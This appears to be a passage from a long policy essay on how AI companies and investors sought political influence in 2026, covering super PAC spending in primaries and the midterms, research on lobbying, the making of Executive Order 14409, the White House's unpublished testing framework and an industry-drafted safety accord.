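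Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national framework that overrides state AI laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead its central nonprofit, Public First Action, which had raised $80 million by June. Anthropic had given the nonprofit $40 million by August, according to Jenkins. Both networks run separate committees for Democratic and Republican candidates.

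The two networks' positions overlap more than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that both support some guardrails, including protections for children, and differ mainly on preemption. Even on preemption, Carson said that overriding state laws would be acceptable if Congress replaced them with a comprehensive federal law.

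The contest is only roughly OpenAI against Anthropic, though journalists often describe it that way. The known OpenAI money in Leading the Future came from Brockman personally rather than from the company. Anthropic did give corporate money, but on the condition that Public First Action not spend it on elections. The company explained in February that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). The condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for public education about AI frees other money for campaigns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own. Public First Action doesn't publish its donor list, but Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had contributed.

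Other committees favour regulation too. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with support from union members, AI safety researchers, and current and former OpenAI employees. John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also gave money, which put him on the opposite side from the firm's founders. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, funds You Can Push Back, a super PAC that works mainly on AI regulation.

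Meta has concentrated on the states. Its committees planned to spend $65 million on pro-industry state candidates in California, Illinois, Texas and elsewhere. It also joined Google in a $10 million committee for California legislative races. A state legislator's campaign costs far less than a congressional one, so each dollar may have more effect than one spent by Leading the Future.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-linked political groups before the 2026 election. The total includes Anthropic's money, so it doesn't measure opposition to regulation. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) cites a count of spending in federal elections, which found that by late June committees that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million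 and their opponents $22 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong about federal elections when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### The Bores primary

Most of the safety side's lead came from one race. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is safely Democratic, so the winner of the June Democratic primary would almost certainly take the seat.

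Leading the Future made Bores its first big target and spent more than $8.1 million against him. Committees that support AI regulation then spent about $19 million to support him. Jenkins puts Public First's share at $13 million, while Stan puts it at about $15 million. Guardrails Alliance spent $285,000 late in the race. In total, the AI groups spent about $27 million for or against Bores in the primary.

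Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39 percent of the vote. No AI group had spent heavily on Lasher, but he had received $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

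It is unclear whether Leading the Future's spending defeated Bores, since Lasher was the favourite throughout. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports safety legislation, argued that the attacks helped Bores. Calvin said Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous and brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. That is plausible, but Calvin is an ally, and little-known candidates often rise in the polls during a campaign anyway. The attacks also attracted $19 million in support for Bores, so nobody can separate the effect of the advertisements from the effect of the response to them.

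Leading the Future's choice of target reveals more about its aims than the result does. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties. Leading the Future supported the final law but still spent $8 million against Bores, who had wanted a stronger one. The law already existed, so the spending can't have been meant to stop it. The group may have wanted to keep Bores out of Congress, but one new member has little power, as the writer Molly White pointed out in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). White thought the main purpose was to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg much the same about both networks. In his view, Leading the Future wants legislators to expect punishment for pushing regulation without the industry, and the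 other network wants them to expect help.

If so, the message was muddled, because the man who beat Bores promised to pursue much the same policies. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his primary for the state Senate after denouncing AI money in his campaign. The spending may still have deterred other legislators, but this would be hard to detect. If a legislator read about the $8 million and decided to sponsor a bill on something else, no record would show it.

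### The results in November 2026

After New York, the AI super PACs became more cautious as public anger about data centres and job losses grew. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

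AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that White runs. Their results in close races were poor. The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, listed the competitive races with a winner. These are the ones in which AI groups had spent money, sometimes only in the primary:

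| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
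| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican); $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Marshall lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican); $977,000 from You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Rutinel won |
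| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

The AI industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. Stan put the spending there at $4.8 million, somewhat above White's figure, and traced it to two committees linked to Leading the Future. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

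These results do not show that AI money hurt the candidates, because the committees had mostly backed Republicans in close seats in a bad year for Republicans. Democrats took control of Congress that night and won eight of the nine races, whichever side the AI groups were on. Wealthy donors with no particular interest in AI also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reported that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

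AI may have contributed to that bad year. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credited anger about data centres with helping Democrats, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But the results can't show how many votes that anger changed in a Senate race.

### Why a win rate does not measure influence

Political committees like to advertise the share of their candidates who won, but that share is almost no evidence of influence. By early July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet run. Every candidate backed by Public First had won except Bores.

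A committee's expected win rate is the average chance of winning among the candidates it backs, given its spending. The number of seats it can expect to change is the sum of the increases in those chances that its spending causes. A committee that backs 90 certain winners and 10 certain losers has a win rate of 90 percent but changes no seats. One that raises ten candidates' chances from 40 to 55 percent each has an expected win rate of only 55 percent but gains 1.5 seats on average.

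Fairshake's spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future seems to have followed a similar plan in the autumn, when it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Some of the candidates it backed in primaries were also already strong. Fox News reported that it pledged $1.5 million to three candidates in reliably Republican districts, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement. The primaries as a whole are better evidence that the committees' spending mattered, because a contested primary in a safe district decides who goes to Congress. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and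 Sledge found that most of it went to races whose outcome was in doubt. Some of that money may have changed who won. But in the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups spent heavily and "lost often" (Fortune, 2026).

A political committee may benefit from spending money on a candidate who is certain to win, because the winner will vote on AI bills for years and may remember who helped.

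### What research says money buys

The largest study of lobbying outcomes, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), suggests that money matters less than most people think. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists randomly sampled 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for about four years. The side with more money didn't reliably win, and nothing changed on roughly 60 percent of the issues.

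The study gave two main reasons. Each side of an issue usually includes some rich organisations, so the money partly cancels out. Existing policy also reflects earlier struggles between the same interests, which makes it hard to change and gives its defenders a large advantage. The study is a limited guide to AI because it ended years before super PACs existed. It also sampled only issues that already had lobbyists, so it would have missed any question that an industry had kept off the agenda.

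Donors fund both sides of the AI policy debate, at least in federal elections. Leading the Future's donors want Congress not to pass strict safety rules, but most bills fail anyway, so the absence of such rules is weak evidence of the donors' influence. They also want Congress to override state AI laws, which is a much better test of their influence because it requires a new statute. So far they have not succeeded. CNBC noted in July 2026 that congressional Republicans had tried and failed several times to preempt state AI laws, despite the support of the industry's richest donors.

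The crypto industry looks like a counterexample. It spent heavily in 2024, and in 2025 Congress made a policy change the industry wanted, passing a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. But voters had elected a president who campaigned as a friend of crypto, so some of this would probably have happened without Fairshake, the industry's super PAC. Crypto companies were also more united than AI companies are, and few voters cared about stablecoins. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White thinks Fairshake's power over Congress depended on fear, and that members now have less reason to be afraid.

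There is better evidence that donors get access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in a randomised experiment published in 2016. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting with local supporters about a bill. All the supporters had given money to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that they were donors, and described them to the rest as constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

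Because the descriptions were randomly assigned to offices, the difference can't be due to donors choosing friendlier politicians. The experiment doesn't show that a meeting changes a vote. It also involved ordinary local donors, not a network with $100 million, and the effect could be larger or smaller at that scale. If money mainly buys access, giving to politicians in safe seats makes sense, and the Campaign Legal Center's claim that corporations tend to get the policies they "bought and paid for" goes well beyond the evidence.

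### Whether public attention weakens the companies

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business has more influence over policy when voters aren't paying attention. Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Takeovers can put many people out of work, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern them, so politicians have little to gain from the subject and leave it to those who know it. In all four countries, organised company managers largely got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributed this to the managers' expertise and legislators' deference rather than to campaign donations. When voters start to pay attention, politicians have a reason to learn the subject and oppose business, which then loses some of its advantage.

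By June 2026, AI had risen in importance to American voters more than any other issue that the polling firm Blue Rose Research tracked, but it still ranked only 29th of 39. An NBC News poll in March found that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

Several events since then fit the theory. The super PACs withdrew from contested races as the public turned against the industry. Candidates found it useful to attack AI money, and Lasher and Bores both favored regulating AI and competed over who would do it. The super PACs also tend to run advertisements that never mention AI, which makes sense if their donors do better when voters are thinking about something else. On this view, Leading the Future made a mistake in New York, because its attack on Bores drew national attention to a safety bill that few voters had heard of. The growth in lobbying may also be a sign of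 weakness, since a company that could rely on officials' deference wouldn't need to double its lobbying budget.

The election doesn't yet confirm Culpepper's theory. The theory is about the rules that governments adopt, and the new Congress hasn't met. It also depends on public attention to the particular rule, and the public is angry mainly about data centres, electricity bills and jobs. Hardly anyone votes on the computing threshold in a safety law or the deadline for an incident report. The companies could therefore lose local fights over data centres and still get their way on technical safety provisions, which seems the most likely outcome for now. A serious incident that voters blamed on a frontier model could change that quickly.

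### Proposed remedies and their limits

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works for tighter campaign finance law, proposes better disclosure, stricter rules to keep super PACs independent of candidates, and an end to the legal doctrine that permits unlimited spending.

Disclosure is the easiest reform to defend in court. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld requirements to disclose who pays for political advertising. Congress could make politically active nonprofits such as Public First Action name their large donors. It could also act on complaints about Leading the Future, which moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a summary of Sledge's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke existing disclosure rules. Those rules are hard to enforce because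 the FEC has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most decisions need four votes. Disclosure would also have changed little in Manhattan, where the press had already reported who was behind the advertisements.

Current law also allows stricter rules on what counts as independent spending. The Supreme Court has long let Congress limit spending that a group coordinates with a candidate, treating it as a contribution to that candidate. Tighter rules could, for example, stop a super PAC and a campaign from sharing consultants. They would not affect a campaign like the one against Bores, which needed no candidate's cooperation.

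Only the third change would cap the sums. In *Citizens United* the Court reasoned that independent spending doesn't corrupt officials, and it rejected the argument that the government may restrict rich speakers to keep them from drowning out everyone else. The Campaign Legal Center's main complaint about the AI industry is that it drowns out others, so a law based on that complaint would fail unless the Court reversed itself or the country amended the Constitution. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Some reformers hope to limit contributions to super PACs without either step, because an appeals court, not the Supreme Court, struck down the earlier limits. Maine's voters approved such a limit in 2024, but a federal court blocked it in 2025.

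A cap on election spending would restrain both sides. In New York, it would have stopped both Leading the Future's $8 million and the $19 million that went to the candidate who wrote a safety law. It would not limit lobbying, because the First Amendment separately protects the right to petition the government. Companies that could no longer spend freely on elections would probably hire more lobbyists.

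## Access to officials and rules drafted with the companies

Access is the chance to make a case to an official who is about to make a decision. The best-documented attempt by technology investors and executives to change federal AI policy in 2026 consisted mainly of phone calls, which a cap on political spending would not have limited. Money can help a company get access, as the experiment with congressional offices showed, but the largest AI developers get it anyway because officials want to hear from them. Meta spent five times as much as OpenAI on federal lobbying in the spring of 2026. Yet when the White House began planning a system for testing new models, it briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

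### How access can shape a rule

A company with access to officials can give them the first draft of a rule. Officials tend to edit a workable draft rather than start again, so the company largely decides what everyone else argues about. In 2013, for example, the New York Times compared a House bill on derivatives trading with a proposal from Citigroup and found the bank's recommendations in more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines. Congress enacted a version of the provision the following year.

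Companies can also supply technical facts. An official who wants 90 days to test a model before release has to know how often developers release models and whether a finished version exists that early. Usually only the developers know. The facts a company supplies may all be true and still bias the rule in its favor, because the company chooses which ones to volunteer.

The industry can also supply an adviser, who helps decide which options reach the president and who else gets a hearing. In a 2006 article, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbying works mostly as a subsidy to officials who already agree with the lobbyist. It gives them research, drafting and political intelligence that they lack the time to produce. If Hall and Deardorff are right, looking for officials who changed their minds will miss most of the effect of access.

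### How Executive Order 14409 came about

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from general release. White House officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing such models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

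The draft they settled on in May was much milder. Gizmodo printed a leaked copy in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Developers could choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

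Most of what is known about the following days comes from unnamed sources. The White House reportedly showed companies the draft on Tuesday, 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Some companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an AFP report in The Standard. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, attended a briefing that week. He told the drafters he could accept the order but wanted a shorter window, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. On Wednesday night or Thursday morning (accounts differ), Sacks phoned Trump to object. Trump called off the signing on Thursday while some invited executives were on their way to Washington.

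*Silicon override* describes three main disagreements between Sacks and the officials who wrote the order. Sacks said that reviews would slow American companies and help China win the AI race, while some officials thought that without reviews China could turn the new models against the United States. Sacks also feared delays to minor updates, but the drafters answered that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. Finally, Sacks warned that a later administration could abuse the system, and officials replied that this order would not bind a later administration. Their reply is correct but doesn't fully address his concern, because reviews become easier to make compulsory once agencies have the staff and procedures for them.

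The role of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is disputed. The Post's sources said that both men helped to persuade Trump. Musk replied that he didn't know what was in the order and that Trump spoke to him only after deciding, and Meta said that Zuckerberg's call also came afterwards. The Post's chronology partly supports them, because it places their calls on Thursday afternoon, and Trump had told reporters that morning that he was postponing the order. The calls may still have hardened Trump's position, since one source said that he told his staff afterwards that the order could not go forward. Gizmodo also mentions reports that the order was postponed because too few chief executives could come to the ceremony.

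Trump said his reason was that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China and could have been "a blocker".

Two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they favoured the order, according to Kahn. People who spoke to Semafor for *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* said its opponents stopped it because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. That is close to what Hall and Deardorff would predict.

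Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost identical to the leaked May draft, except that the government's testing window fell from 90 days to 30. In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source credited Sacks with shortening the window, keeping the system voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. A source also said that Sacks and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, had pushed for the clause against licensing. But the May draft already made the system voluntary, limited it to advanced models and contained the clause word for word. Sacks may have won those points earlier in the spring, or the source may have given him too much credit. The shorter window, which removes up to 60 days of testing, is the only substantial concession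 visible in the two texts.

The voluntary design is weak evidence of industry influence. The order cites no statute that would let the president require licences, and courts would have quickly blocked a permit system that Congress had not authorised, as Just Security pointed out. However, the government could have asked for more within a voluntary system, and it chose the length of the review window. The Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

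### The framework that the White House kept secret

The order told agencies to design the testing framework "with AI developers" within 60 days, so the companies' role in drafting it is public, but the framework itself has not been published. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete, and added that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

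Officials presented the final version to company staff the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported this in September and added that companies had earlier sent back "red lines" on the draft. The phrase could mean edits to the wording or demands the companies would not drop, a difference that matters for judging their influence. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Officials also told them the White House would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

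Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported this exemption, citing three people. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials said they might include open models later. The final version contained no process for companies to report incidents to the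 public, a gap that became embarrassing after the Hugging Face break-in.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July and a draft executive order dated 24 May. Officials therefore had a new draft three days after Trump cancelled the ceremony.

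The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. It also claimed the exemption for internal government documents. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply that exemption to papers an agency had exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests. If the companies helped write the framework, that could be an argument for publishing it.

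Some critics think the arrangement gives the government too much power over the companies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the administration approved. Some on the right agree. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute used almost the same words to Semafor.

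Critics think the White House's unpublished AI framework favours the companies that have seen it. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish it. They wrote in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews.

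These views are compatible, since a permit can burden a large company and still protect it from competitors that find permits harder to get. The evidence for the licensing view is stronger. The government held back two companies' models, though before the framework was finished and, in Anthropic's case, under a separate legal power. The claim that incumbents benefit rests mostly on inference. If the reports about exemptions are right, most small developers have nothing to comply with. The more likely disadvantages are that a company approaching the frontier can't tell whether its next model will be covered, and that the large developers help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The letter doesn't name any company that secrecy has harmed so far.

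Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how far officials moved toward the companies' position, because only the government has all the drafts.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Eight weeks after that meeting, on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a voluntary agreement at a White House lunch. In this case the public has the final text, because Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social media platform. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

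1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
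4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether governments should eventually write the measures into law. Stan (2026) noted in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that it contains no penalties or timetable. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

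The signatories were Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The account of who wrote the accord depends on unnamed sources, though on more of them than usual. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) was the first to report it. The idea reportedly came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests. Two more sources confirmed this to Semafor, and Stan reports that five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico a similar account. Two of the five said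 Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, but this doesn't confirm that he drafted it.

If the reports are right, Zuckerberg wrote the accord, the government's main public statement on frontier safety, in about a week, even though it covers his own company. The accord replaced no federal safety law, and Trump had resisted new rules before the dinner with Zuckerberg, so Zuckerberg did not necessarily weaken a rule. On paper, the accord is stricter than California's SB 53 in one respect, because it includes the outside audits that the state's legislators removed. But no official can penalise a company that skips the audit. The board committee may not restrain Zuckerberg much either, since he controls a majority of Meta's votes and can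 replace its directors.

The accord could matter more as a starting point for legislation, as the companies' own safety policies did before it. Legislators who take up frontier AI in 2027 will find that six companies have already accepted a structure in which each chooses its own controls and hires its own auditor. A bill that gave a public agency the power to inspect models would have to depart from that structure. Zuckerberg's influence would be much easier to judge from whether legislators treat the accord as a minimum or as the most they can ask for than it was from the signing.

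### Advisers, former officials and conflicts of interest

Sacks could reach the president by phone partly because he had worked for him. Several people who shape AI policy have moved between government and the industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), went to Anthropic in 2025. That year Rishi Sunak, who had created the UK's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

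Expertise can explain moves between government and AI developers, since few people understand frontier AI and most of them have worked in the industry. Research on lobbyists suggests that employers also pay for connections. In 2012, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator fell by about 24 percent when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so clients must have been paying largely for the relationship. No comparable study of AI policy exists, and an official who hopes for a job at a developer could favor the company in ways that leave no trace.

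Advisory bodies give executives a more formal kind of access. In March 2026 Trump appointed Zuckerberg and Huang to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks and Kratsios lead. The Biden administration had also put executives, including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI but not Zuckerberg, on an AI advisory board. Federal law generally requires such bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes, but these requirements don't apply when an executive calls an official or meets one for lunch.

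Sacks has faced the most serious conflict-of-interest questions. He co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology companies, and kept working there while advising the White House part-time. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances unless they receive a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, on the basis that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help.

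Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said his side had rebutted its accusations in detail before publication. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules for part-time officials, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and that the job had cost him money.

A waiver can make a conflict of interest lawful without removing it. An investor with stakes in hundreds of AI companies gains if regulation stays light, whatever his motives. But Sacks also strongly believes in rapid AI development and thinks regulation would hand the lead to China. Someone with those beliefs and no investments could have made the same phone call in May, so outsiders can't tell from the public evidence how much each motive mattered. This is a good reason to base conflict rules on what an adviser owns, which outsiders can check.

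### What companies put in public comments

In ordinary federal rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone and must consider them before issuing the final rule. The president does not have to follow this procedure, and neither the order nor the accord went through it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether companies use comments for "information capture", which means gaining control of a decision by flooding the regulator with technical material. The researchers collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies, choosing only those to which the government later published a response. These had attracted 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed short attachments, mass campaigns and unreadable files. Businesses had submitted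 709 of the remaining comments. The researchers used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against documents they had annotated by hand. They then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organisations and topics.

Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than every other group except private individuals. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which most often cited websites.

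Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of it. More of these commenters were civil society organisations (13) than businesses (10). When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses may be attempting information capture by citing their own work. The evidence for this seems weak, because the 64 percent figure is based on 117 citations, and universities cited their own research far more often.

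Overall, the study concludes, more cautiously and with better support, that public comments alone do not appear to be a means of information capture in AI policy. But it counts citations rather than measuring influence. A company's most persuasive evidence may be a fact about its own models, for which there is nothing to cite. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the documented arguments to them. Companies that can comment on a draft privately also have little reason to put their best material in public comments.

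Comments may not change rules much. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also cite research finding that businesses still have more influence over final rules than other commenters.

### The case for close consultation, and some remedies

Officials would write worse rules if they stopped talking to the companies. A testing system needs secure access to unreleased models, and only the developers can explain how to provide it without exposing the models to theft. The government also has few testers of its own. Consultation can also reveal a mistake while it is easy to fix. If the 90-day window really had delayed every minor security update, the drafters would have needed someone to tell them. A voluntary system also needs consultation because a company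 that dislikes the terms can stay out.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability would help developers train models to score just under the threshold. The 28 organisations accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but asked for its standards, requirements and structure. That request seems hard to refuse, since publishing the number of days, the conditions of access and the method of choosing trusted partners would do little to help a hacker. The European Commission published successive drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose models while companies were still arguing over it.

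Publishing drafts would probably do more good than any other remedy, because outsiders could see what changed after each round of comments and ask why. A register of meetings would be easier to keep but less effective. British ministers already publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, but these often describe the subject in only a few words. The Trump White House does not publish its visitor logs, which would not have recorded Sacks's call in any case. A useful register would have to include calls and messages about a pending decision, and any wording that a company supplied.

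Cooling-off periods stop officials from lobbying their former colleagues for a time. US law generally bars senior officials from contacting their old department on someone else's behalf for one year. Biden's ethics pledge extended this to two years for his appointees, and Trump revoked the pledge on his first day back in office. A longer period would make it harder for companies to buy connections, but it could also keep experts out of government if they expected to be unemployable afterwards. A longer period would also not have stopped Sacks from giving Trump his own opinion. The rules also need to be enforceable. The committee that advised former British ministers on new jobs told Sunak not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, but it had no power to punish him if he did.

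Stricter conflict-of-interest rules could require part-time advisers to sell their holdings in any sector they advise on, or to stay out of decisions that affect it. Congress could also limit waivers and require their prompt publication. These rules would exclude some people who know the industry well, which is a real drawback because the government has so few of them.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and regulate the decisions themselves. An administration that restricts a model would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress could override it. This would protect developers against arbitrary treatment and let their competitors see who had received favours. It would not help when officials decide to do nothing, because there would be no restriction to disclose or challenge.

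## Fear of harming markets and economic growth

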